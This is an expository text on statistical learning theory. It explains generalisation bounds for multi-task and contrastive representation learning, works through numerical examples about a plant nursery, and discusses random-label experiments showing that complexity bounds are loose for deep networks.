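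Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, bound the gap between expected and empirical loss, averaged over the T tasks. Take linear heads with weight norm at most 1, and a loss between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every representation in the class and every choice of heads satisfy

average gap ≤ c₁G/(nT) + c₂N/(n√T) + √(9 ln(2/δ)/(2nT)),

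where c₁ and c₂ are constants that do not depend on the problem. G is the Gaussian average of the representation class. This is its Gaussian complexity before division by the sample size, with a separate random number for each feature of each photograph. N is the greatest length that the list of all nTd feature values can have.

For many common classes, G grows like √(nT), so the first term, which accounts for learning the shared representation, shrinks like 1/√(nT). If a typical feature value is about 1, then N is about √(nTd), and the second term, which accounts for learning the heads, is about √(d/n). All nT photographs help to choose the representation, but only n help to choose each head. The slack also shrinks as nT grows, because replacing one photograph changes the average loss by at most 1/(nT).

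In this example, the constants are one and the representation term is 10/√(nT). With d = 4 features, n = 100 photographs per species and δ = 0.05, the terms are as follows.

| Tasks | Representation | Heads | Slack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.21 |

With a single species, the bound is vacuous. With a hundred, the representation term falls from 1 to 0.1, but the head term stays at 0.2 however many species are added. To halve the head term, the nursery needs 400 photographs of each species.

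The guarantee covers only the average, so an average gap of one percentage point over 100 species could come from a gap of 100 points on one species and none on the others.

Sharing also helps only if the representation discards much of the input. Maurer and colleagues analyse d linear features of inputs spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions. As the number of tasks grows, their bound approaches √(d/D) times the standard bound for learning each task separately, ignoring constants. For 4 features and 100 input dimensions, the ratio is 0.2. If there are about as many features as input dimensions, joint training isn't worth the extra computation.

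Maurer and colleagues ran simulations with 50 input dimensions and between 5 and 150 tasks, with 5 to 150 examples each. Joint training did better than separate training when there were many tasks with few examples each. Allowing five features when the tasks shared two did little harm, but allowing two when they needed five hurt performance badly. The theory predicted well the shape of the region, in numbers of tasks and examples, where joint training did better, but not its scale. To draw that region from the bounds, they had to use 100,000 input dimensions and up to 10¹¹ tasks. They attributed this partly to loose estimates in the derivation.

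### How the chain rule separates the two costs

Symmetrisation gives a single complexity for the combined class of representations and heads. Splitting that complexity into separate terms for representations and heads requires two properties of Gaussian averages that averages over random signs lack.

The first is a contraction rule for maps with several inputs and outputs. The rule used for losses applies a function to one number at a time, whereas a head takes in d features at once. Let Y be a set of lists of numbers, and let φ be a map that never increases the distance between two lists by more than a factor λ. Then

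G(φ(Y)) ≤ λG(Y).

This follows from Slepian's lemma, which compares two families of normal variables with mean zero. If the mean squared difference between any two members of the first family is no larger than that between the corresponding members of the second, the first family's expected maximum is no larger either. For the sums that define a Gaussian average, the mean squared difference between two members equals the squared distance between their lists, so the limit on φ ensures that the lemma's condition holds.

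This rule fails for random signs. Take the two lists (1, 1)/√2 and −(1, 1)/√2. Their average best match with two random signs is 0.71. Rotating the lists by 45 degrees gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which raises the average best match to 1, although the rotation leaves all distances unchanged. With normal variables, the average is 0.80 before and after the rotation. In higher dimensions the increase can be arbitrarily large, so no constant factor would make the rule hold for random signs.

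Contraction is enough if the head is fixed, but training chooses the heads after seeing the data. Maurer (2014), in *A chain rule for the expected suprema of Gaussian processes*, allows for this choice. Let 𝒢 be a class of maps that all have Lipschitz constant at most λ, and let 𝒢(Y) contain every result of applying one of them to a list in Y. For any fixed list y₀ in Y,

G(𝒢(Y)) ≤ C₁λG(Y) + C₂D(Y)R + G(𝒢(y₀)).

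D(Y) is the greatest distance between two lists in Y. R measures the freedom to choose the map. For two lists y and y′, the best 𝑔 in 𝒢 for each draw of normal random numbers is the one whose change from 𝑔(y′) to 𝑔(y) best matches that draw. R is the average of this best match divided by the distance between y and y′, taken for the pair that makes the ratio largest.

The proof bounds how much better a single map can match the random numbers on y than on y′. The largest such advantage is on average at most R times the distance between y and y′, and it is rarely much larger. Michel Talagrand proved that when the differences within a family of random variables are limited in this way, the family's expected maximum is at most a multiple of G(Y) plus a term for the average advantage.

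In the nursery example, Y is the set of possible lists of feature values and 𝒢 is the set of all ways to choose T heads. The class of heads affects the first term only through λ, and the class of representations affects the second only through D(Y). With linear heads of norm at most 1, λ is 1, R is at most √T and D(Y) is at most 2N. If the class includes the representation that is always zero, taking it as y₀ makes the last term zero. Dividing the remaining terms by nT gives the bound's terms for the representation and the heads.

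The constants C₁ and C₂ come from Talagrand's theorem and are large. Maurer calls this a major shortcoming and therefore describes the result as preliminary. The chain rule thus shows how each term changes with n and T, but is poorly suited to calculating a certificate.

### A species that was not in the training data

So far, the guarantee covers the species used in training. If the nursery starts growing a new species, it may want to keep the representation and fit only a new head.

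To say anything about new tasks, Maurer and colleagues assume that tasks are themselves random draws from an "environment", a probability distribution over tasks. The T training tasks and the new one are independent draws from it. The expected loss now averages over the new task, its n training examples and a fresh example to predict. For linear heads with norm at most 1, this loss exceeds the best achievable with full knowledge of the environment by at most

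√(2π)·G/(T√n) + √(2π)·√(v/n) + √(8 ln(4/δ)/T),

where v is the largest mean squared length of the feature vector for any representation in the class. The head cost is again about √(d/n), up to a constant. But G grows like √(nT), so the representation cost now shrinks only like 1/√T.

In the illustration, this term becomes 10/√T, where T is the number of tasks, here one per species. With 100 species it is 1, even with a million photographs of each, and it falls to 0.1 only with 10,000 species. For a given δ, the slack also depends only on T. With its actual constant, it is 0.59 for 100 species at δ = 0.05.

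The proof has two steps. The first predicts the training loss on a future task from the training losses on past tasks, and the second goes from that training loss to the expected loss. More examples per task improve only the second step. In the extreme case where each task consists of a single labelled photograph repeated n times, T tasks carry only as much information as an ordinary sample of T photographs.

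### Task diversity

Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that a bound with rate 1/√T does not improve as n grows, although most applications learn a representation from a few tasks with many examples each. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, add that assuming only independent random tasks cannot give a better rate, since Maurer and colleagues had already given an example where the rate cannot be improved. A better bound needs a further assumption about how the tasks are related.

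Du and colleagues assume that one true representation with d features underlies all the tasks, including the new one, and that the training heads between them use every direction in feature space about equally. For linear features of D measurements, and squared error with random noise in the labels, the excess loss on a new task with m examples is of order

Dd/(nT) + d/m,

in units of the noise variance and leaving out logarithms. Learning the new task from scratch gives D/m. With D = 100, d = 4, T = 100, n = 1,000 and m = 100, the shared representation gives 0.004 + 0.04 = 0.044, while learning from scratch gives 1. All nT examples now count towards the representation. The theorem does require n to be well above D, so each training task must have enough data to be learnable on its own. The saving is all on the new task.

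The same analysis covers one large dataset with many classes, where the classes take the place of tasks. This is closer to how people use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Du and colleagues also prove similar results for representations with many features, including two-layer neural networks, when a limit on the weights controls their complexity.

Tripuraneni and colleagues define diversity for general losses and heads. For each task, they measure the extra expected loss that remains when a learned representation replaces the true one, even with the best head. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every representation in the class, the extra loss on the worst new task one wants to cover is at most 1/ν times its average over the training tasks, plus ε.

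For linear heads, ν is roughly the smallest eigenvalue of the average of wwᵀ over the training heads w. Suppose the true features are the share of brown and the number of spots, and every head has length 1. If half the diseases show only as browning and half only as spots, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.5, the highest possible value for two features. If 99 diseases out of 100 show only as browning and the other only as spots, it is 0.01.

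Their bound for logistic regression is, without constants and logarithms,

(1/ν)·[√(Dd²/(nT)) + √(d/n)] + √(d/m).

With D = 100, d = 2, T = 100, n = 10,000 and m = 200, the bracket is 0.034 and the last term is 0.1. The total is 0.17 for the balanced tasks and 3.5 for the unbalanced tasks, compared with √(D/m) = 0.71 for learning the new task alone.

If no training disease causes spots, ν is zero and there is no bound. A representation that records browning correctly but replaces the number of spots with something irrelevant does as well as the true representation on every training task, so training may select either. When a new disease shows only as spots, no head can recover the missing information, and more photographs of brown leaves won't help. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023), a study of models that learn a task from examples in their prompt, describes the same problem. With unlimited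 data on a few tasks, the excess loss on those tasks can vanish while new tasks benefit little.

The nursery would at least notice the missing feature, because the training loss on the new disease would be high. Once the nursery has m photographs of that disease, the representation counts as fixed, and the three-term bound holds for the new head without any assumption about diversity. Diversity matters for a guarantee made before those photographs exist. The nursery can't verify it in advance because it doesn't know which features the new disease will need.

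The faster rates also depend on other assumptions. Both papers assume that the true representation is in the class. Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that inputs have the same distribution in every task. For linear features, Du and colleagues instead assume only that the training inputs vary enough in every direction in which the new inputs vary.

The constants are again a problem. One version of Tripuraneni and colleagues' training guarantee multiplies the complexities by 4,096 ln(nT), which is about 38,000 for 10,000 examples in total.

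### A current example: conditional mean operators

Researchers still prove bounds of this form for new kinds of model. In *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026), Chemlal, Germain and colleagues apply the method to models that predict a whole distribution instead of a single label. Let X be measurements of a sick plant and Y the number of days until it recovers. A conditional mean operator takes any function of Y and returns its expected value given X. For the function that is 1 when Y exceeds ten and 0 otherwise, it returns the probability that recovery takes more than ten days.

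Chemlal and colleagues learn T such operators together. All tasks share two sets of d neural-network functions, one set for X and one for Y, and each task has its own matrix connecting the two sets, which serves as its head. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error of the learned operators is at most

A + ε + CΛ[𝔊(X) + 𝔊(Y) + c√(d/n)] + 2B√(ln(2/δ)/(2nT)).

𝔊(X) and 𝔊(Y) are the Gaussian complexities of the shared functions, averaged over the examples. For networks with limited weights, they shrink like 1/√(nT). The heads contribute √(d/n), as before, and ε is the amount by which the trained model's empirical loss exceeds the lowest possible value. C is an unspecified constant, c limits the size of the features, and Λ and B grow with d and the limits on features and heads.

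A is the lowest average error that any shared functions and heads in the class can reach, and more data does not reduce it. Part of it comes from restricting each matrix to a low rank. If an operator has singular values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 and the matrix may have rank two, an error of at least 0.3² = 0.09 remains. The rest comes from making all tasks use the same functions, and Chemlal and colleagues call A "the price for sharing". In the earlier illustration, going from one task to 100 lowered the representation term of the bound by 0.9. Sharing then lowers the sum of that term and A only if it raises A by less than 0.9. Du and colleagues and Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that a perfect shared representation exists, so sharing adds no approximation error in their settings.

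The bound is numerically weak. With d = 4 and the limits on features and heads set to one, Λ is 10 and B is 112. For 100 tasks with 100 examples each, the slack alone is then 3.0 at δ = 0.05. The error is measured on the operator without its trivial constant part. If this remainder has rank four or less, estimating it as zero, without using any data, gives an error of at most 4.

Chemlal and colleagues prove that the representation's error on a new task, with the best possible head, is at most a constant times its average error on the training tasks with their best heads. The constant is small if the training tasks use all the shared directions and their inputs and outcomes cover the range of those in the new task. Combining this result with the main bound gives a bound on the new task's error that falls as nT grows, until it reaches the approximation terms. This bound doesn't include the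 error added by estimating the new head from a finite sample.

Sharing a representation helped more in the experiments than the constants would suggest. On four families of artificial distributions, with 100 tasks of 400 examples each, it reduced the error by 8%, 39%, 43% and 53% compared with a similar method that learns each task separately. It also beat every other method on the first three families. On the fourth, Nadaraya–Watson regression, a classical smoothing method applied to each task separately, was slightly better, with an error of 0.064 against 0.070.

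Chemlal and colleagues then froze the shared functions and fitted new heads for 100 unseen distributions in each family, using 50 to 400 examples. This did about as well as training from scratch on the simplest family, and its advantage grew with the number of examples on the other three. With very few examples it did worse on some families, which they attribute to the matrix inversion needed to calculate the new head.

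## Representations learned without labels

Multi-task learning still needs an expert to label every training photograph. If the nursery also has a million unlabelled photographs, it can learn the representation from those and use the labelled ones to train the head. Contrastive learning is a common way to do this, and it trains the feature map on comparisons between inputs.

Each comparison starts from one photograph, the anchor x. A second input, the positive x⁺, is related to the anchor. It might be a crop of the same photograph with altered colours. The m negatives are usually other photographs picked at random. Training pulls the features of the anchor and the positive together and pushes the features of the anchor and the negatives apart. With the inner product as the measure of similarity, the usual loss for one such tuple, known as InfoNCE, is

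ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(f(x)·f(xⱼ⁻) − f(x)·f(x⁺))).

With one negative, the loss is 0.37 if the anchor has similarity 0.9 to the positive and 0.1 to the negative. A feature map that gives every photograph the same features has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69.

When the examples are n independent tuples, the three-term bound applies to this loss as it does to any other bounded loss. But it only limits how badly f will match unseen pairs, and the nursery needs f to help diagnose plants. A bound on the classifier's loss therefore needs a transfer term that relates it to the matching loss, unless the positives are chosen so that this term vanishes.

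### Latent classes and the mean classifier

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) gave the first bound of this kind in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*. They assume that the photographs come from latent classes, such as "rose with black spot", that nobody has recorded. To form a tuple, one picks a class at random, weighted by frequency, draws the anchor and the positive independently from it, and then picks a new class for each negative. The downstream task is to tell apart two different classes picked in the same way. The classes and their distributions are therefore the same in both stages, so the analysis does not allow for a change in the inputs.

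The analysis uses a head called the mean classifier. Its weights for a class are the average feature vector of that class, and it assigns a photograph to the class whose average has the larger inner product with the photograph's features. The best linear head has a loss no higher than the mean classifier's.

With one negative, the contrastive loss is ℓ(v), where v = f(x)·f(x⁺) − f(x)·f(x⁻) and ℓ is convex. The mean classifier's loss has the same form, but class averages replace the features of the single positive and negative. Because ℓ is convex, the loss at the average v is at most the average loss (Jensen's inequality), so replacing single examples with class averages cannot increase the average loss. For example, if ℓ is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − v), and v is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average loss is 0.5, but the loss at the average, v = 1, is zero.

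A negative may happen to come from the anchor's own class. Call the probability of such a collision τ. In a collision the two class averages cancel, so v is zero and the loss is 1, both for the hinge loss and for the logistic loss with logarithms to base 2. The contrastive loss L_con is therefore at least (1 − τ)L_mean + τ, where L_mean is the mean classifier's loss averaged over pairs of classes. Rearranging gives

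L_mean ≤ (L_con − τ)/(1 − τ).

With ten equally common diseases, τ is 0.1, and a contrastive loss of 0.28 implies a mean-classifier loss of at most 0.20. Both losses are at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong, so the classifier mislabels at most 20% of leaves. Like the multi-task bounds, this one applies only to the average over tasks.

The inequality is useful only if training can bring L_con close to τ, and Arora and colleagues show that this can fail even when a good representation is available. In a numerical version of their counterexample, a feature map returns two values for each photograph. The first is 1 for diseased leaves and −1 for healthy ones, and the second is 3 in sunshine and −3 in shade. Half the photographs of each class show sunshine, so the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the mean classifier makes no mistakes. But if the anchor is in sunshine, the positive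 is in shade, and the negative is a sunny photograph from the other class, v is −16 and the hinge loss is 17. Averaged over all tuples, the loss is 4.75. A map that sends every photograph to (0, 0) has a loss of 1, so if training can choose only between these two maps, it selects the second, which is useless for classification.

Arora and colleagues treat tuples with a collision separately and bound the loss on these tuples by the spread of the features within each class. Their refined bound is small if some map in the hypothesis class separates the data classes and makes each one compact.

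### The complexity term and the first experiments

The other part of the bound covers learning from a finite number of tuples. With one negative, the trained map's expected contrastive loss exceeds the lowest in the class by at most a constant times

RS/n + R²√(ln(1/δ)/n),

where R limits the length of the feature vectors. S is the average best match between random signs and all the feature values in the sample, before division by n, with a separate sign for each of the d features of each input. The separate signs come from a contraction rule for losses that depend on many features at once. For many classes of maps S grows like √(nd), so the first term shrinks like √(d/n). None of these n tuples needs a label.

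Arora and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small images in 100 classes, and on 3,029 Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a class and its sentences as examples. They used the labels to draw each positive from the anchor's class, so their independence assumption held by construction. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over tasks with the stated number of classes. In the last column, the class averages come from five labelled examples per class.

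| Task | Trained with labels, mean classifier | Contrastive, trained head | Contrastive, mean classifier | Contrastive, five labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 2 classes | 95.9 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 90.6 |
| Images, 5 classes | 89.8 | 80.9 | 79.4 | 75.7 |
| Sentences, 2 classes | 97.7 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 96.9 |
| Sentences, 10 classes | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 83.5 |

Contrastive training matched training with labels on sentences, but on images it fell behind as the number of classes grew. With all 100 classes, a case the theory doesn't cover, it reached 36.9% accuracy, against 69.9% for training with labels. When only a tenth of the labels were available, it beat ordinary supervised training by almost 4 points on the 100-class task and by 5 points on two-class tasks.

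The Jensen step also suggested a better training method. When several positives and several negatives come from the same two classes, averaging their features before calculating the loss brings it closer to the loss of the mean classifier. On a film-review task, averaging in blocks of ten gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with at most 87.7% for an earlier contrastive method with the same type of network.

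### The number of negatives

Practitioners found that using many negatives helps. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, used 32,768 for each anchor. The 2019 bound gets worse as the number of negatives, m, grows. The loss depends on m differences in similarity, which multiplies the complexity term by √m. Each tuple also contains m + 2 inputs, so S itself grows by another factor of about √m, and the complexity term grows roughly in proportion to m overall. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* that with 65,536 negatives, as in one well-known image model, the bound needs at least 65,536² × d tuples, where d is the number of features. For 100 features, that is about 430 billion tuples.

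Lei and colleagues reduced the dependence on m, the number of negatives per tuple, to a logarithm by bounding the change in the loss by the largest change in any single difference. The 2019 proof used the length of the vector of changes instead. If each of 65,536 differences changes by 0.1, that length is 25.6, but the logistic loss changes by at most 0.1. It is therefore enough to approximate each difference separately. They split the n tuples into nm triples, each with one anchor, one positive and one negative. The complexity measured on the triples is of order 1/√(nm), and returning to tuples multiplies it by √m, which leaves 1/√n. If the training loss is zero, another version of the bound shrinks like 1/n.

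The constants are still far too large for the bounds to certify a learned representation's loss. With features of length 1 and a million tuples, each containing 1,000 negative examples, the complexity term in the 2023 bound is more than 80, although the loss itself cannot exceed 8.9. This calculation assumes that the class contains −f for every map f in it.

Nong, Ledent and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning*, used covering arguments to obtain bounds for deep networks that depend logarithmically on m. In their basic bound the product of the layers' norms is squared, because the loss multiplies one output of the network by another. Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, notes that the 2023 bounds can still grow with m, because they contain the largest input norm, which tends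 to increase with the number of inputs. He uses the averaging over negatives inside the InfoNCE loss to show that the generalisation error levels off as m grows, provided the feature map varies smoothly with its parameters.

All these results allow more negatives, but none shows a benefit from using them. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds that improve as the number of negatives, m, grows. With n anchors, the gap is O(1/m + 1/√n) in the supervised setting, where labels show which inputs are unrelated and each anchor has its own negatives. It is O(1/√m + 1/√n) in the self-supervised setting, where all anchors share one set of m negatives.

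Li and colleagues define the expected loss differently, so these rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Arora and colleagues and Lei and colleagues compare the training loss with the expected loss on a fresh tuple that also has m negatives. Li and colleagues instead use an expected loss that compares every anchor with the entire population of negatives. Their gap therefore includes the error from using only m negatives, which the earlier definition excludes and which shrinks as m grows. The rest of the gap comes from the finite number of anchors. It is of order 1/√n up to logarithmic factors and does not depend on m, much as in the 2023 bound.

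The loss contains the logarithm of an average over negatives. Estimating it from m negatives introduces a bias that shrinks like 1/m and a random error that shrinks like 1/√m. Suppose each negative contributes 1 or 3 with equal probability, so that the full population gives ln 2 = 0.693. With one negative, the logarithm is 0.549 on average, which is 0.144 too low. With two negatives it is 0.072 too low, and with 100 only about 0.001. Any single set of 100 negatives also has a random error of about 0.05. These random errors largely cancel across anchors if each anchor has its own negatives, leaving mainly the bias, but they don't cancel if all anchors share the same negatives.

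The constants depend heavily on the temperature θ, which divides the similarities before exponentiation. With features of length 1, the supervised bound on the error from using m negatives is 2θ·exp(8/θ)/m, which is about 6,000/m at θ = 1 and about 10³⁴/m at θ = 0.1.

To test the self-supervised result, Li and colleagues trained CLIP models on 6, 10 and 14 million image–text pairs. The number of negatives, m, ranged from 1% to 100% of the number of pairs, n, and each model processed 320 million samples in all. They measured accuracy on ImageNet without further training, and how often a search ranked the right image or caption first on two other datasets. Performance rose with m until m was between √n and n, closer to n, and then levelled off. The theory for shared negatives suggests that this should happen at n. The results only roughly support the predicted scaling, because the largest dataset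 was little more than twice the size of the smallest and each was tested with only five values of m.

Arora and colleagues had also found that adding negatives stopped helping beyond some point, and they expected too many to do harm. With ten equally common classes and 20 negatives, the chance that at least one negative shares the anchor's class is 88%. Li and colleagues use the labels to exclude such collisions in the supervised setting. In the self-supervised setting, they draw negatives from the whole population and evaluate the result by search. There are no latent classes in this setting, so these collisions do not arise.

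### Search as the downstream task

Suppose the nursery wants to use its features to find related pictures in an archive. A natural measure of success is the probability that a related picture ranks above an unrelated one. Li and colleagues prove that any scoring function with the lowest possible contrastive loss also maximises this probability. Such a function ranks pictures by how much more likely they are to occur as positives than as negatives, which is the best possible order. For other scoring functions,

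shortfall in ranking probability ≤ √(2 × excess contrastive loss/θ).

At θ = 1, an excess loss of 0.02 allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points. The excess has to fall to 0.0002 to guarantee a shortfall of at most 2 points.

Whiteley compares two random searches through m unseen items. One picks items according to their learned similarity to the query, and the other according to how likely the process that generates positives is to turn the query into each item. The expected InfoNCE loss minus ln m is within O(1/m) of the cross-entropy between the two searches, which measures how poorly the first matches the second.

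Neither result needs latent classes, since both define "related" by the process that generated the training positives. This makes the link to the downstream task very direct, but it also limits what the guarantee covers. If the positives are crops of the same photograph, a perfect search may only find the photograph a crop came from, which doesn't tell the nursery which leaves are diseased.

### Positives that come from the same photograph

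Two crops of one photograph show the same leaf, in the same light, with the same disease, so they are not independent draws from the class of diseased leaves. The Jensen step still applies, but averaging over an anchor's positives gives the average feature of that photograph's crops, which may be far from the class average.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, turn this distance into a transfer term. The internal discrepancy is

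Disc(f) = E‖(mean feature of the positives of x) − (mean feature of the class of x)‖,

where E averages over anchors. If the contrastive loss is convex and changes by at most η times the change in the positive's features, then

L_mean ≤ L_con(f) + η·Disc(f).

For InfoNCE, η is the maximum length of the feature vectors. The loss on the left side of the bound compares the anchor's class with m randomly chosen classes, which may include the anchor's own. The map f̂ trained on a finite sample of tuples satisfies the same kind of bound. Its terms are the lowest contrastive loss in the function class, the discrepancy of f̂, and a complexity and slack term that shrinks as the number of independent tuples grows.

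Suppose half of the diseased leaves have rust and half have mildew, and a single feature is −1 for rust and +1 for mildew. Crops of the same leaf show the same disease, so an anchor and its positives are always in the same cluster. The mean feature of an anchor's positives is therefore −1 or +1, but the mean over all diseased leaves is 0. The discrepancy of this class is 1, however many pairs the nursery collects.

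Adding a second feature for healthy leaves, −1 for young leaves and +1 for old ones, shows how this can affect a diagnosis. The four clusters are equally common, with the diseased ones at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the healthy ones at (0, −1) and (0, 1). With one negative, the contrastive loss is 0.36. But both class means are (0, 0), so the mean classifier gives every leaf the same score for both classes, and its loss is 0.69. The bound allows up to 1.36. A trained linear head can't solve the problem either, because no straight line separates the diseased clusters from the healthy ones.

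A large discrepancy is not always harmful. If each of the four clusters has its own feature, equal to 1 for that cluster and 0 for the others, the discrepancy is 0.71, but the mean classifier makes no mistakes. The bound on its loss is 1.12. Wang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error rate from the loss. For two equally common classes and one negative, that limit would be more than 200% here.

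Still, no general bound can omit the discrepancy term. Wang and colleagues construct examples in which every class mean is zero, the discrepancy equals R, and the contrastive loss is arbitrarily close to its minimum. With two classes and ten negatives, 100 features are enough to bring the loss within 0.1 of its minimum. As the number of negatives grows, the difference between the classifier's loss and the contrastive loss approaches η·Disc, so the bound becomes tight for these examples.

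Many earlier assumptions amount to limits on this discrepancy. If the positive is an independent draw from the anchor's class, as Arora and colleagues assume, the discrepancy is zero, so their bound has no such term. In general, it is at most the average distance between the features of an anchor and its positive, plus the average distance between a photograph's features and its class mean. Contrastive training directly reduces the first distance, but whether it reduces the second depends on the data, the network and the training algorithm.

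Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls features together when they are already closer than some threshold. In their experiments this improved the accuracy of linear heads, most clearly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The penalty wouldn't help with rust and mildew, though. The two clusters are 2 apart and the threshold in the experiments was 0.5, so the penalty has no effect on pairs from different clusters.

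The nursery needs labels to estimate the discrepancy, because its definition contains class means. But if the nursery has separate labelled photographs, it can bound the loss of a new head directly, without a transfer term. The discrepancy is more useful for deciding which positive pairs to collect. Pairing different photographs of the same plant, taken weeks apart as the disease develops, would connect more of the class than pairing crops of a single photograph.

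### Many tuples from one pool of examples

The bounds of Arora, Lei, Wang and their colleagues all assume that the tuples are independent, but in practice people form many tuples from the same pool of examples. The nursery can form 249.5 million different triples of anchor, positive and negative from 500 photographs of diseased leaves and 500 of healthy ones. Each photograph appears in about 750,000 of these triples (0.3%), so a single unusual photograph affects all of them.

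Treating the triples as independent would give a slack of 0.00008 at δ = 0.05, for losses between 0 and 1. An argument by Hoeffding gives a more realistic figure. If any three photographs can form a triple, the pool can be divided into 333 triples that share no photographs and are therefore independent. The average over all possible triples equals the average over all such divisions, so it fluctuates no more than the average of 333 independent triples, and the slack is 0.067. Statisticians call an average over all tuples from a sample a U-statistic. With m negatives per tuple, N photographs give about the same slack as N/(m + 2) independent tuples.

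In supervised contrastive learning, the positive must share the anchor's class and the negatives must not, so one can't divide the pool without looking at the labels. Nong and Ledent study this case in *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026). Their 2025 method estimated the loss for each class and added up the results, weighted by class frequency. The proof required an accurate estimate for every class, so the number of labelled examples needed grew in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the frequency of the rarest class. The 2026 analysis allows larger errors for rare classes, because they contribute little to the total. The same method then needs a number of examples proportional to the number of classes or the number of negatives, whichever is larger.

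They also propose a second method, which first allows collisions and then corrects for them. Let τ now be the probability that at least one of the m negatives shares the anchor's class. One estimates the loss over all tuples, L_all, and the loss over tuples with at least one forced collision, L_coll, and calculates

(L_all − τL_coll)/(1 − τ).

This is close to, but not exactly, the loss without collisions. The number of examples needed is proportional to m/(1 − τ)² times the squared complexity of the loss class.

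Suppose each tuple has ten negatives and there are 1,000 diseases, nearly all equally common, but the rarest accounts for one photograph in 100,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the squared complexity is multiplied by 100,000 in the 2025 analysis, 1,000 in the refined analysis and about 10 for the second method. The second method also needs around 10,000 examples regardless of complexity, but for a large network the complexity term is much bigger.

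In experiments where one class made up about half of the data, the second method usually did better on rare classes. Nong and Ledent measured performance on the five rarest classes with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. For handwritten digits with three negatives, the second method scored 0.92 and the class-by-class method 0.78. With seven negatives, the scores were 0.93 and 0.25. On a harder set of colour images, both methods did badly, scoring 0.21 and 0.17 with seven negatives.

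Without labels, nobody can tell which tuples contain a collision, so this correction can't be used. The self-supervised bound of Li and colleagues covers the dependence that arises because all anchors share the same negatives, but it assumes that those negatives are independent of the positive pairs. In their CLIP experiments, the negatives came from the same dataset as the pairs, so one anchor's negative could be another's positive. They describe finding more realistic assumptions as an open problem.

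## Why the complexity term is too large for deep networks

The bounds for shared and contrastive representations all include the complexity of a class of feature maps. When the feature map is a deep network, that class is usually rich enough to fit random labels, and the complexity term is then close to its maximum. Two obvious remedies are to restrict the class to networks with small weights or to networks that training reaches.

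### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on real labels, then replaced every label with a random class and trained again with the same settings. They mainly used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The table gives accuracies in per cent for classifiers trained without any of the usual methods against overfitting.

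| Network | Weights | Real labels, training | Real labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100 | 85.8 | 100 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100 | 52.4 | 100 | 10.5 |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

All four networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was no better than guessing. Training took longer than on real labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. It still reached 91.2% with dropout and weight decay, two common methods for reducing overfitting.

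Fitting random labels is close to the experiment that defines Rademacher complexity. We can turn the ten classes into two groups by calling five of them "plus" and the other five "minus". Each random label then gives a random sign, with plus and minus equally likely, and a network that fits all 50,000 random labels also matches all 50,000 signs. The empirical complexity is an average over all draws of the signs, but by McDiarmid's inequality a single draw is rarely far from that average. With 95% confidence, the empirical complexity of the two-group classifiers is at least 0.989. The complexity term alone is therefore about 99 percentage points, for a network that gets 14% of the ten-class test images wrong.

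A sharper calculation can't fix this, because the Rademacher complexity of a class of classifiers doesn't depend on the labels. The training error is zero on both the real labels and the coin-toss labels, so the three-term bound has the same value for both. The true error on coin-toss labels is 50%, so a valid bound must be at least 50% for both.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any labels on n distinct inputs with d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, in a direction that keeps them distinct. Each hidden unit outputs zero below its threshold and rises linearly above it, with one threshold just below each projected input. The lowest input then activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. One can then set the output weights in this order, choosing each to give the next input its label.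 For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 2,352 numbers, this takes 102,352 weights. The smallest network in the table has almost twelve times as many.

For simple classes, we know exactly when random labels become too hard to fit. Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, connect the complexity to the lowest possible number of errors on random labels, which physicists have calculated since the 1980s. A linear classifier on d independent Gaussian features can typically fit random labels perfectly while n is below 2d, so its complexity stays near 1. Beyond that, the complexity falls roughly like √(d/n). Abbara and colleagues describe the Rademacher bound as a worst-case bound because it allows for data with no rule to learn.

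### Small weights and large margins

Giving similar images different labels requires a steep function, which needs large weights. A natural response to the random-label experiments is therefore to count only networks with small weights. This works well for linear predictors, because the bound BR/√n depends on the norm of the weights, not their number.

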